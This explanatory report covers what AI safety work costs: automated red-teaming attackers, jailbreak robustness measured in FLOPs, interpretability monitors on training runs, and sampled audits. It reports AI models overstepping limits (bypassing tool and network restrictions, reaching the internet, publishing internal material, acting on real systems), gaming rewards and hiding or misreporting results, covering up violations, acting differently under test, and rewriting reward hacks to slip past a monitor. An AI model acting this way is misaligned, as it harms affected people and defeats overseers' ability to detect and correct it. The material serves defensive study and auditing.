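Training an attacker also amortizes compute, because each new attack then takes a few model calls instead of a long search. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red with about as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. They call this the largest documented safety training run.

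The attacker and several defenders train together. In each round, the attacker receives a goal and a place to put its text, such as one search result in the defender's task. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. The attacker earns a reward if the attack succeeds, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the original task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new methods.

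Programs and AI judges check each attack and give no reward if it is invalid. Without these checks, the attacker could learn to win by changing things that a real attacker couldn't control. The checks use extra compute, but they keep the defenders from training on unrealistic attacks.

The test runs add compute too. Suppose the attacker and the policy are the same size, and the attacker tests ten drafts, writing as much text for each as the policy writes in response. Generating the text from both models takes 40*NT* FLOPs. If the policy then writes 32 rollouts against the finished attack, generating and training on them takes 256*NT*, so testing the drafts adds about 16 percent. With only four rollouts per attack, it would add 125 percent. Training the attacker at the same time would add more.

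GPT-Red found working attacks on all of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5 models. In scenarios from a 2025 competition, it succeeded more often than human red-teamers. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6, and had used weaker predecessors for every production model since GPT-5.2. The company trained several progressively stronger attackers within six months, so the fixed cost of each was spread over a short period of use. Since a stronger defender helps to train the next attacker, OpenAI presumably treats training attackers as a continuing expense.

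Academic versions are much smaller. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trained attackers with 7 to 14 billion parameters and found that training against a relatively strong model produced attacks that worked better on unfamiliar models. It used GPT-4.1 as both the target and the judge, so the developer paid for two outside model calls on top of the attacker's compute. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) used one model as both attacker and defender, which avoids keeping a second set of weights in memory. That model became more robust than one trained on a fixed set of attacks.

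An attacker stays useful longer if it generalizes well. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter attacker that could pursue goals it hadn't seen in training, given only a written description. This could save the compute needed to train a new attacker for each kind of failure. However, the paper did not test whether training on the resulting attacks makes a model safer, leaving that to future work.

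### Measuring robustness in FLOPs

Most evaluations report how often an attack succeeds within a fixed number of attempts. But one attempt can take far more compute than another. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose plotting the success rate against the compute an attacker has spent. They summarize the curve by the average number of FLOPs per request at which half of the attacks have succeeded:

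$$C_{@0.5} = \min_{\lambda}\left\{\bar{C}(\lambda) : \hat{R}(\lambda) \geq 0.5\right\}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the maximum number of attack steps, $\hat{R}$ is the share of attacks that succeed within that limit, and $\bar{C}$ is the average compute they use. A higher value means the model takes more compute to break.

The table compares Qwen3-4B with a version that had further safety training through reinforcement learning. It gives the compute needed for half of the attacks to succeed, in trillions of FLOPs, followed by the success rate after ten steps.

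| Attack | Original model | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 21.2; 86% | 24.5; 83% |
| Requests rewritten by another model | 31.3; 98% | 44.8; 75% |
| Word search guided by gradients | Never reached half; 36% | 189.0; 67% |

Safety training made the two attacks that use less compute harder, but made the one that uses the most compute easier. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained attacks in natural language. A gradient-guided search can find token strings unlike any in that data. A model learns to resist only the attacks found by the search run during training, so a developer who uses little compute for that search may leave weaknesses that a search with more compute can find.

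In this example, an attacker who wanted to break half of the requests would still choose the templates, because they need the least compute. The weakness to gradient attacks would matter more if the developer blocked the templates. The attacks also take very little compute in absolute terms. The template attack uses 24.5 trillion FLOPs, about 1 percent of the compute needed to generate and train on one 10,000-token rollout with a 32-billion-parameter policy.

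Later training can also reduce robustness. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested several checkpoints of Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model. After supervised fine-tuning, template attacks needed 52 trillion FLOPs to succeed half the time. The compute needed fell to 41 trillion FLOPs after preference training and 26 trillion after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. A developer who runs adversarial training early would therefore need to test the model again after the last stage.

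FLOP counts can also make a larger model look more robust than it is. Gradient attacks took 20 times as much compute to reach a 50 percent success rate on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as on a half-billion-parameter one. But the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each search step takes roughly 15 times as much compute, which accounts for most of the increase rather than the number of steps. An attacker may also be able to search on a small model and use the resulting attacks on a larger one. Attacks found on the half-billion-parameter model worked 15 percent of the time on Qwen3-8B.

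*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolkit for testing models against attacks, counts the compute for finding an attack separately from the compute for using it. An attacker who can reuse a successful prompt only has to search for it once. The toolkit also corrects errors in how earlier software handled tokens, and these corrections raised one attack's measured success by up to 28 percent. A faulty attack can make a model look robust, and running the attack with more compute won't necessarily reveal the mistake.

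Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to beat a particular defence. They cite earlier work in which such attacks broke 12 published defences more than 90 percent of the time, although the success rates originally reported for attacks on most of these defences were near zero. The compute a standard attack needs is therefore only an upper estimate of what a well-informed attacker would need.

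## Which interpretability tools are too costly to run on every episode?

An attack can show that a model fails, but not what happened inside the model. A linear probe can detect some of what happened, but only for a concept that a developer has already named and labelled. Other interpretability tools help people find things they weren't looking for. Sparse autoencoders split activations into features that people can try to interpret, circuit tracing follows how those features lead to a particular answer, and activation-to-text models describe activations in sentences.

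A sparse autoencoder can take a lot of compute to train but takes little to run. Most of the compute for activation-to-text models goes into running them.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations at one point in a model, *x*, and converts them into a much longer list of features, *f*, most of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild the activations from the features:

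$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the weights, without labels, to keep $\hat{x}$ close to *x* while using few features at a time. Ideally each feature matches one concept, such as deception or French text, but nothing guarantees this.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) trained autoencoders on three kinds of activations in every layer of two Google models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and in a few layers of a 27-billion-parameter model. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. The project used over 20 percent of GPT-3's training compute, or about 6 × 10²² FLOPs.

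Most of this compute went into covering so many layers and settings. An autoencoder with 131,000 features processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, an older Google design. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about a day. One such autoencoder for the 9-billion-parameter model has about 0.94 billion weights, so training it takes roughly 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, less than a thousandth of what the whole project used.

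The autoencoder also needs activations to train on, and generating them by running the 9-billion-parameter model over 8 billion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, three times as much as training the autoencoder. Lieberum and colleagues saved the activations to disk because they trained many autoencoders on the same ones. One set from one layer took up about 100 tebibytes, and the full collection about 20 pebibytes (22 petabytes). They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs at least ten times less than generating them again once. A developer who already knew the right settings could generate the activations during training and store nothing.

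To build Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion autoencoder parameters, covering all sizes of Gemma 3 up to 27 billion parameters. At a cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, the storage would cost about $2.2 million a month. Google paid these fixed costs and released the autoencoders free, so other researchers pay only to run them.

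### Reading the features

Reading features requires only the encoder, the first half of the autoencoder. For a 70-billion-parameter policy with a width of 8,192, computing 131,000 features at one layer takes about 2.1 billion FLOPs per token, or 0.4 percent of an 8*N* step. Computing a million features at one layer would add 3 percent. Computing 131,000 features at each of 80 layers would add 31 percent, slightly more than an equal-sized judge would add by reading every rollout.

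With the Gemma Scope autoencoders, a developer who needs only 100 features can compute just those, using about as much compute as 100 linear probes. This is possible because each feature is set to zero when it falls below its own threshold. Other designs keep only the strongest few features for each token, so the software has to compute all of them to know which to keep.

Someone also has to work out what the features represent. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that having a language model write explanations for 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. At those rates, explaining the more than 30 million features in the first Gemma Scope would cost at least $26,000 with Llama or $170,000 with Claude. A person spending one minute per feature would need more than two working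 years to explain a single autoencoder with 262,000 features.

### Watching features while Claude Mythos Preview trained

In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's testing), Anthropic described how it used sparse autoencoders to monitor the model's reinforcement learning. Researchers chose features related to reward hacking, deception, distress and awareness of being evaluated. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the card, the software periodically sampled training transcripts and flagged those in which a feature reached its 99th percentile. It then grouped similar transcripts and filtered them for concerning behaviour.

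In one flagged transcript, a feature that Anthropic had labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for grading criteria. In another, features for snooping and bypassing security were active while the model got around the limits of its browser tools to run shell commands. In a third, a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while the model emptied files that it couldn't delete. This raised a concern that training on such episodes could teach the model to ignore signs that it is doing something wrong.

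This audit was not used as a training signal. As with a probe, reading the features takes little compute if the software saves the policy's activations during generation, and much more if the policy has to process each transcript again. Checking only a sample of episodes reduces this compute and, probably more importantly, the number of transcripts to review.

Tracking more features also increases the number of transcripts to review. If a monitor tracks 20 unrelated features and flags the top 1 percent of transcripts for each, it flags about 18 percent of the sample. The flagged transcripts therefore need grouping and filtering even with a strict threshold. Selecting extreme activations works well for finding striking examples, but it doesn't measure how often a behaviour occurs, and it misses behaviour for which nobody chose a feature.

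### Explaining a $30,000 training run

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided the one-time compute of training an autoencoder by using an existing one. They had spent about $30,000 training a 235-billion-parameter model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and often betray each other. To find out what had changed during training, they ran the text of 900 games through Gemma 3 27B and read the activations with a Gemma Scope 2 autoencoder.

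Running Gemma on the games takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, which a modern GPU could do in three or four hours. This estimate assumes about 50,000 tokens per game and counts most tokens twice, because Gemma read the games in overlapping windows. This method saves compute, but its features come from Gemma's activations as it reads the games, so they can't reveal anything in the policy's own activations that doesn't appear in its text.

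Yan and colleagues looked for features that became more or less common over 25 training steps. A language model explained each feature, discarded the uninteresting ones and grouped similar ones. The researchers also had language models summarize the games and propose changes directly from the summaries.

To test a proposed change, they showed an AI judge two short samples, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came first. The change passed if the judge was significantly more accurate when told about it.

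| Source of the proposal | Passed the test |
|---|---|
| Groups of features | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Single features | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Summaries by language models | 3 of 14 (21%) |

The groups identified changes such as the model correcting itself mid-thought and adopting the persona of Napoleon. The test somewhat favoured features, because one sample in each pair came from text where the feature was active. A person reading a random game might find the same proposal less useful.

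People's opinions predicted usefulness poorly. Three experts rated 54 proposals and found the grouped features much clearer and more helpful than single ones. They also rated the summaries highly, although most of the summaries failed the automated test. In a second study, people tried to use the proposals. Some features helped, but Yan and colleagues concluded that even features that seem interesting and helpful can be "worse than useless" to people. The researchers also added what they had learned to an untrained agent's prompt, which raised its score by 14.2 percent.

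These results suggest that people's time is a larger expense than the compute for reading features. A developer who acted on every plausible explanation could waste far more on follow-up experiments than the few dollars of GPU time it took to find each one.

### Inspecting preference data before training

A developer can also read features in the training data, which takes one pass over a fixed dataset instead of a pass over new rollouts at every step. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used statistical tests on preference data to find features that were significantly more or less common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. A person then decides which of these differences the model should learn.

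By the FLOP rule, reading the dataset with a model as large as the policy takes 2*N* FLOPs per token. Common preference-training methods take about 8*N*, because the policy trains on each answer and a frozen reference model also reads it. Inspection therefore adds about 25 percent to the compute for one pass of training. Reusing the reference model's activations would bring the added compute close to zero. Later runs on the same data can reuse the inspection results.

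Bhalla and colleagues used this process on Dolci, a public preference dataset. They found that training on it made a model easier to jailbreak than it had been after supervised fine-tuning. Goodfire found a similar problem in OLMo 2's preference data, but only after training had produced the harmful behaviour.

Once a developer has found an unwanted concept, there are four ways to stop the model from learning it:

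- They can remove or give less weight to data in which the concept explains the preference.
- They can add a prompt that asks for the concept during training and remove it afterwards. The model then has less reason to learn the concept as a general habit.
- They can push the policy's activations towards the concept during training, so that the weights don't have to change to produce it.
- They can subtract a score for the concept from the reward.

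The last option replaces the reward *r* with

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s_u(x,y)$$

where $s_u$ measures how strongly answer *y* expresses the unwanted concept *u*, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The score can come from an autoencoder feature or a probe, so an expensive inspection can lead to a training signal that uses very little compute.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the four methods by planting traits such as overconfidence and excessive cheerfulness in 5 percent of the training prompts for an 8-billion-parameter model. All four methods substantially reduced the traits, but filtering individual tokens was less reliable for traits that spread across a whole answer.

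### Tracing how a model reached one answer

Autoencoder features show which concepts are active, but not how they interact. To study those interactions, researchers build a *replacement model*, in which interpretable features substitute for some of the original model's parts. Anthropic's circuit-tracing method uses a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each of its features reads activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.

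A cross-layer transcoder is very large because each layer's features need separate output weights for that layer and every later one. For a model with 42 layers, that makes 903 sets of output weights instead of 42. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which has 42 layers and a width of 3,584, a transcoder with 16,384 features per layer would have about 55 billion parameters, six times as many as the model itself.

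Using it also takes a lot of compute. Researchers choose one output token, trace backwards to find the features that most affected it, and draw the result as an *attribution graph*. If the software follows 1,000 features and runs a backward pass for each, at up to 2*NT* FLOPs for a rollout of *T* tokens, one graph takes up to 2,000*NT* FLOPs. That is up to 250 times the compute for generating the whole rollout and training on it, and the graph explains only one token. A person or an AI agent still has to interpret the graph.

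Researchers therefore use attribution graphs to check explanations they already have. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Automated tests of the model's behaviour had found this kind of case, and descriptions of its activations suggested it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that the model relied more on its earlier answer than on the tool's result.

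### Describing activations in words

Those descriptions came from a *natural language autoencoder*, which has two parts that both start as copies of the model under study. The first writes a description of one activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the first part when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, while the second part is trained to rebuild it more accurately.

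For Gemma 3 27B, this reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,150 at $2 per GPU-hour. That figure excludes an earlier stage, in which both parts of the autoencoder learn from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. During the reinforcement learning, the share of the activations' variance captured by the reconstructions rose from 0.38 to 0.71. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that training could be too expensive for the largest models because it involves two language models. However, a trained autoencoder seems to work on later fine-tuned versions of the same model, so a developer may not need to train a new one for each checkpoint.

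The describer takes a lot of compute to run because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. If it is as large as the policy, explaining one token takes 1,000*N* FLOPs, compared with 8*N* to generate that token and train on it. Describing a 10,000-token rollout in full would produce about 5 million tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider running the describer infeasible for every token of a production training run, and impractical even for a single transcript much longer than 10,000 tokens.

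The *Jacobian lens* gets words from activations with much less compute. A Jacobian is a matrix that estimates how a small change in one set of numbers would affect another. The lens averages these matrices over many token positions once. After that, it needs only one matrix multiplication per layer to find the words that an activation makes more likely. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by sorting activations into clusters and discarding those that gave poor results. The new version still uses one matrix per layer, so the improvement takes no extra compute. But it produces separate words, and an investigator learns less from these than from a written description.

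The table compares the compute for a 70-billion-parameter policy with 80 layers, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and rollouts of 10,000 tokens, assuming the activations have already been saved.

| What the developer runs on every rollout | Overhead on an 8*N* step |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder with 131,000 features, one layer | 0.4% |
| Jacobian lens, one layer | 0.4% |
| Sparse autoencoders, all layers | 31% |
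| Written descriptions of 50 tokens | 63% |
| Written descriptions of every token | 12,500% |

Describing 50 tokens in one rollout out of a hundred would add only about 0.6 percent to the compute, but such a small sample can miss the relevant passages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used 50 random tokens per transcript to check whether Opus 4.6 recognized that it was being tested. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, they detected this recognition less often this way than by reading what the model wrote. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the sample mostly missed the short passages where the model mentioned a test.

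On other tests, the descriptions showed signs of this awareness in more than 5 percent of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned it in writing. The descriptions also helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it answered. This led researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

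The descriptions also often include false details, such as a quotation that isn't in the text, though their general themes are more accurate. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, but checking for repetition means describing more tokens, which takes more compute.

A good reconstruction score doesn't prove that a description is accurate. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers trained an autoencoder for a 7-billion-parameter model, starting from deliberately implausible descriptions. It rebuilt activations nearly as well as the normal version, although 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. A developer who used an autoencoder's descriptions to decide rewards would risk training on false claims, even with unlimited compute.

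### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this has proved difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Another reason is the growing number of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved and investigators needed to know why.

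A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar change by Google DeepMind's team, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues for the working hypothesis that people can understand most of a network's own neurons directly, without first training an autoencoder to separate mixed concepts. In an improved image model, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. If this holds for large language models, developers could avoid the one-time compute needed to train sparse autoencoders, because the model computes its neurons anyway. They would still have to label the neurons and study how they interact.

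According to Lindsey, turning activations into text has been easier than explaining whole mechanisms, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. Each description takes 500 tokens, so these monitors can hardly describe every token of ordinary traffic. They presumably read a small selection of activations or use a method that takes less compute.

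## What can an audit of a sample catch, and how do laboratories run one?

When a check takes too much compute to run on every rollout, a developer can run it on a random sample. The rarer the behaviour, the larger the sample has to be. Suppose the behaviour appears in a fraction *r* of episodes. The detector has a recall of *q*, meaning that it flags a fraction *q* of the episodes in which the behaviour appears. A randomly chosen episode then has a chance of *rq* of producing a correct flag, and the chance that *n* episodes produce at least one is

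$$P = 1-(1-rq)^n$$

For a 95 percent chance, the developer needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-rq)} \approx \frac{3}{rq}$$

With 80 percent recall, an audit needs about 37,000 episodes to have a 95 percent chance of catching a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 episodes, and about 3.7 million for one that appears once in a million. If an audit of 37,000 episodes finds nothing, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the behaviour is rarer than one in 10,000, but not that it never happens.

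A run of 1,000 steps with 1,024 rollouts each produces about a million rollouts. Having a model as large as the policy read 37,000 of them adds about 0.9 percent to the compute of an 8*N* run. A one-in-a-million behaviour would appear about once in the run, and even an audit of every rollout would have just a 56 percent chance of flagging it.

A cheaper judge with half the recall has to read twice as many episodes, so it saves money only if it costs less than half as much per episode.

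### False alarms and people's time

Detectors also flag harmless episodes, which someone then has to review. The table assumes 80 percent recall, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and five minutes of human review per flag. Episodes are 10,000 tokens long, and the judge reads them at $0.50 per million tokens, the price of Gemini 3 Flash. In each row, the chance of at least one correct flag is 95 percent.

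| Rate of the behaviour | Episodes | Cost of reading | False alarms | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 370 | $2 | 4 | 20 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37,000 | $190 | 370 | 31 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.7 million | $19,000 | 37,000 | 3,100 hours |

Each audit produces about three correct flags on average. For the rarest behaviour, finding those three among 37,000 false alarms would take one person a year and a half of full-time work. At $50 an hour, checking the flags costs about eight times as much as the judge's reading, whatever the size of the audit.

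Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes how the company reduces this work when monitoring its staff's use of the model. Claude Opus 4.6 reads most of the traffic from common coding agents and a small sample of the rest, and flags about 1 percent. A second stage discards 95 percent of the flags on full exchanges and summarizes the most worrying of those left. People then read about 50 transcripts a week.

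Each stage can also lose real cases. When Anthropic mixed five transcripts from a red-teaming exercise into a day's traffic, the second stage forwarded four. It also dropped two real incidents in which the model had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, although the first stage had flagged both. The recall in the formula is therefore the product of the recalls at every stage, including human review. If people wrongly dismiss a quarter of the real cases that reach them, recall falls from 80 to 60 percent, and the audit needs 50,000 episodes instead of 37,000.

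Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags on flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

### When the behaviour clusters

An environment is the simulated setting in which the policy does a task, and the rules that score it. Reward hacks tend to cluster because a loophole in one environment is open to every rollout there. If a run uses 1,000 environments equally often, and the policy exploits a loophole in 10 percent of its rollouts in one of them, that hack appears in one of every 10,000 rollouts across the run.

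The formula still holds if the developer draws 37,000 rollouts at random from the whole run. But if they read 370 rollouts from each of only 100 environments, they have a 10 percent chance of including the faulty one. Reading 100 rollouts from every environment would almost certainly catch the hack, and would also make it easier to recognize, because a sound environment would produce about one false alarm and the faulty one about nine flags. A reviewer could start with the environments that had the most flags instead of working through 1,000 separate alerts.

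Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives an example of concentrated misbehaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. At that rate, a reader with 80 percent recall would need only about 17 runs for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one such case, but all of those runs would have to come from that exercise.

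Anthropic had a related problem when it searched for cases where Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It missed a fourth because its search for relevant transcripts had left out some in which a model also had internet access, so even a perfectly accurate detector would not have found it.

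The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including reinforcement learning episodes. A simple filter first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude read the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious. If each transcript had 10,000 tokens and the price were $0.50 per million tokens, reading 9.2 million transcripts would cost about $46,000, compared with $2.4 million for all 481 million. Both figures are probably low, since agents' transcripts can be far longer.

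The four incidents consisted of seven runs, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner. With 80 percent recall, a 95 percent chance of catching one would have required a random sample of more than 200 million transcripts. Anthropic knew where to look, so it found three of the incidents in a set of 141,000.

A detector's misses can also cluster, which the formula doesn't account for. A judge with 80 percent recall might catch four in five examples of every kind of hack, or it might catch every example of four kinds out of five and none of the fifth. In the second case, the chance of catching a hack of unknown kind can't exceed 80 percent, however many episodes the judge reads.

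### Reviewing a training run

Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a tendency to reward hack that Anthropic didn't notice until late in training. Since then, Anthropic has built tools to monitor what models learn during reinforcement learning. It started with a handful of classifiers and later moved to an automated review of every environment, before and during training.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a review of the model's behaviour during training. Anthropic ran this review separately from its feature monitoring, which used the same kind of transcripts. The company sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the run. Claude Opus 4.6 summarized each transcript, condensing long ones piece by piece, and rated how surprising or concerning the behaviour was. Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

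| Behaviour | Share of training episodes |
|---|---|
| Getting around limits on access when blocked | about 0.2% |
| Trying to get past network restrictions to reach the internet | about 0.05% |
| Succeeding | about 0.01% |

When the model reached the internet, it downloaded data that let it take a shortcut on its task. In a sample of 300,000 transcripts, about 150 would contain an attempt to reach the internet and about 30 would contain a successful one, enough for several people to examine the pattern.

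An audit of this size is much less likely to find rarer behaviour. With 80 percent recall, an audit of 300,000 transcripts has a 95 percent chance of catching behaviour that occurs in at least one in about 80,000 episodes. In Anthropic's internal use of early versions of the model, clear attempts to cover up a violation appeared in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. If they were equally rare in training, the audit would have had at most a 21 percent chance of flagging one.

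Anthropic says it automatically screened "a significant fraction" of the transcripts from reinforcement learning, but gives neither the percentage nor the number that people read in full. For the alignment assessment as a whole, which also covered tests outside training, experts read "hundreds or thousands" of transcripts and spent many hundreds of hours.

Those readers also check the judge. In the key settings where a Claude model served as monitor or scorer, including the training review, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts by hand. Anthropic chose a substantial minority of these by random sampling, text searches or other methods that didn't depend on the judge's scores, because reading only flagged transcripts would have revealed false alarms but not missed cases. The readers found few important cases that the judge had missed. Still, tens of hours is enough for perhaps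 a few hundred transcripts, which is too few to estimate the judge's recall well on behaviour as rare as one in 10,000.

### Measuring the monitor's recall

Anthropic also tested a key component of its training monitor on examples it knew to be bad. The monitor reliably detected several datasets that earlier research had used to cause emergent misalignment. In a set of realistic reward hacks, it flagged about 90 percent of the hacks often enough that each would have counted as a severe issue in training. The hacks it missed mostly resembled ordinary weak or incomplete work.

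Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite the detected examples to make them harder to notice. With one attempt, detection rates fell by 1 to 60 percent, but every hack still counted as severe. When the model could make up to 50 edits and see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it got about 40 percent of the hacks below the threshold for severe.

Anthropic considers the test with repeated edits unrealistically harsh because Anthropic doesn't train models against this monitor, so the policy gets no feedback on what the monitor detects. The test gives a rough indication of what might happen if Anthropic did train against it. Reinforcement learning would give the policy far more than 50 attempts, but wouldn't show it the monitor's reasoning.

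Checking environments before training takes less work than checking episodes, because one fix protects every later rollout. Anthropic checks its environments for loopholes and for mismatches between the prompt and the reward. This caught many problems before training began, but the company hasn't measured how many it misses, and some faulty environments got through.

### One model investigates another

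Training episodes show only how a model behaves on training tasks. To see how it behaves elsewhere, Anthropic runs an *automated behavioural audit*, in which one model puts another through a wide range of invented situations. Anthropic describes four steps:

1. People write short descriptions of about 1,150 scenarios, such as an opportunity to deceive a user or a request to help with a crime.
2. An investigator model acts out each scenario. It can write the target's instructions, play the user, invent tools and their results, and rewind the conversation to try something else.
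3. A judge model reads the target's behaviour and scores it on several dozen measures.
4. Researchers compare the scores with those of earlier models.

Each audit has 2,300 sessions, two per scenario, and a session can include dozens of conversations. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also let the investigator give the target real tools on isolated computers, sometimes with copies of the company's own code.

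By the FLOP rule, the compute an audit takes depends mainly on how much text the models process. If the investigator, target and judge are each as large as the policy and together process 200,000 tokens per session, an audit takes as much compute as generating and training on about 11,500 rollouts of 10,000 tokens. That equals about 11 training steps of 1,024 rollouts, so an audit every 100 steps would add 11 percent to the compute for training. At an average price of $5 per million tokens, an audit would cost about $2,300, or $1 per session. Sessions on real computers could be much longer. Anthropic runs these audits "regularly during training" but doesn't say how many steps apart.

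An investigator can find bad behaviour that a random sample would miss, because it sets up situations in which that behaviour is likely. This raises *r* in the formula, but it also means the results don't show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Each scenario gets only two sessions, so if the target misbehaves in 10 percent of sessions on one scenario, the audit has about a 15 percent chance of catching it there.

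An audit finds more when the investigator model is better at the job. Anthropic had previously used an older model as the investigator so that no model would grade its own behaviour. But Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at drawing out surprising behaviour, so the company ran one set of investigations with Opus 4.6 as investigator and judge and another with Mythos Preview in both roles. The two sets produced different findings but ranked the models similarly, with no sign that Mythos Preview favoured itself. Running the second set doubled the compute, but the company needed both sets to check for this bias.

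Anthropic has tested the method on models it deliberately made misbehave. In one exercise with an older Claude model, automated auditing found 7 of 10 planted quirks without human help. More recently, Anthropic's alignment assessment failed to detect a model trained to misbehave only in conditions the tests did not include. The company's monitors did detect the harmful behaviour when it occurred, and its training monitor flagged the data used to create that behaviour.

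The audits also gave little warning of Mythos Preview's most serious problems. Early versions searched for passwords they weren't supposed to have, and one published internal material on a public website. These actions mostly happened in long sessions on computers connected to a network, which the investigator has difficulty imitating. Anthropic delayed the first version's release to its staff for 24 hours while teams ran about a dozen quick checks in parallel, including a larger behavioural audit. The teams found no reason to stop the release, and the worst behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use. The company blames the short time limit, the small group of testers and the large number of transcripts needed to find rare behaviour.

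Running more sessions wouldn't have solved all of this. Anthropic's analysis of the model's activations suggested that, in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, extra sessions make the measurement more precise but don't correct that bias.

### Outside reviews

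A developer that audits its own model chooses both the sample and the threshold for concern, so outside reviewers can add a useful check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used its own measurements and nonpublic evidence from Anthropic to assess the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of risks from the AI agents they use internally. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of internal use and found several new weaknesses, and the company has since fixed some of them.

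Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered its models up to July. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

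They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples found only in the internal version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues based this review only on the internal version of the report. They could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but they couldn't draw their own sample of transcripts or measure a monitor's recall. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

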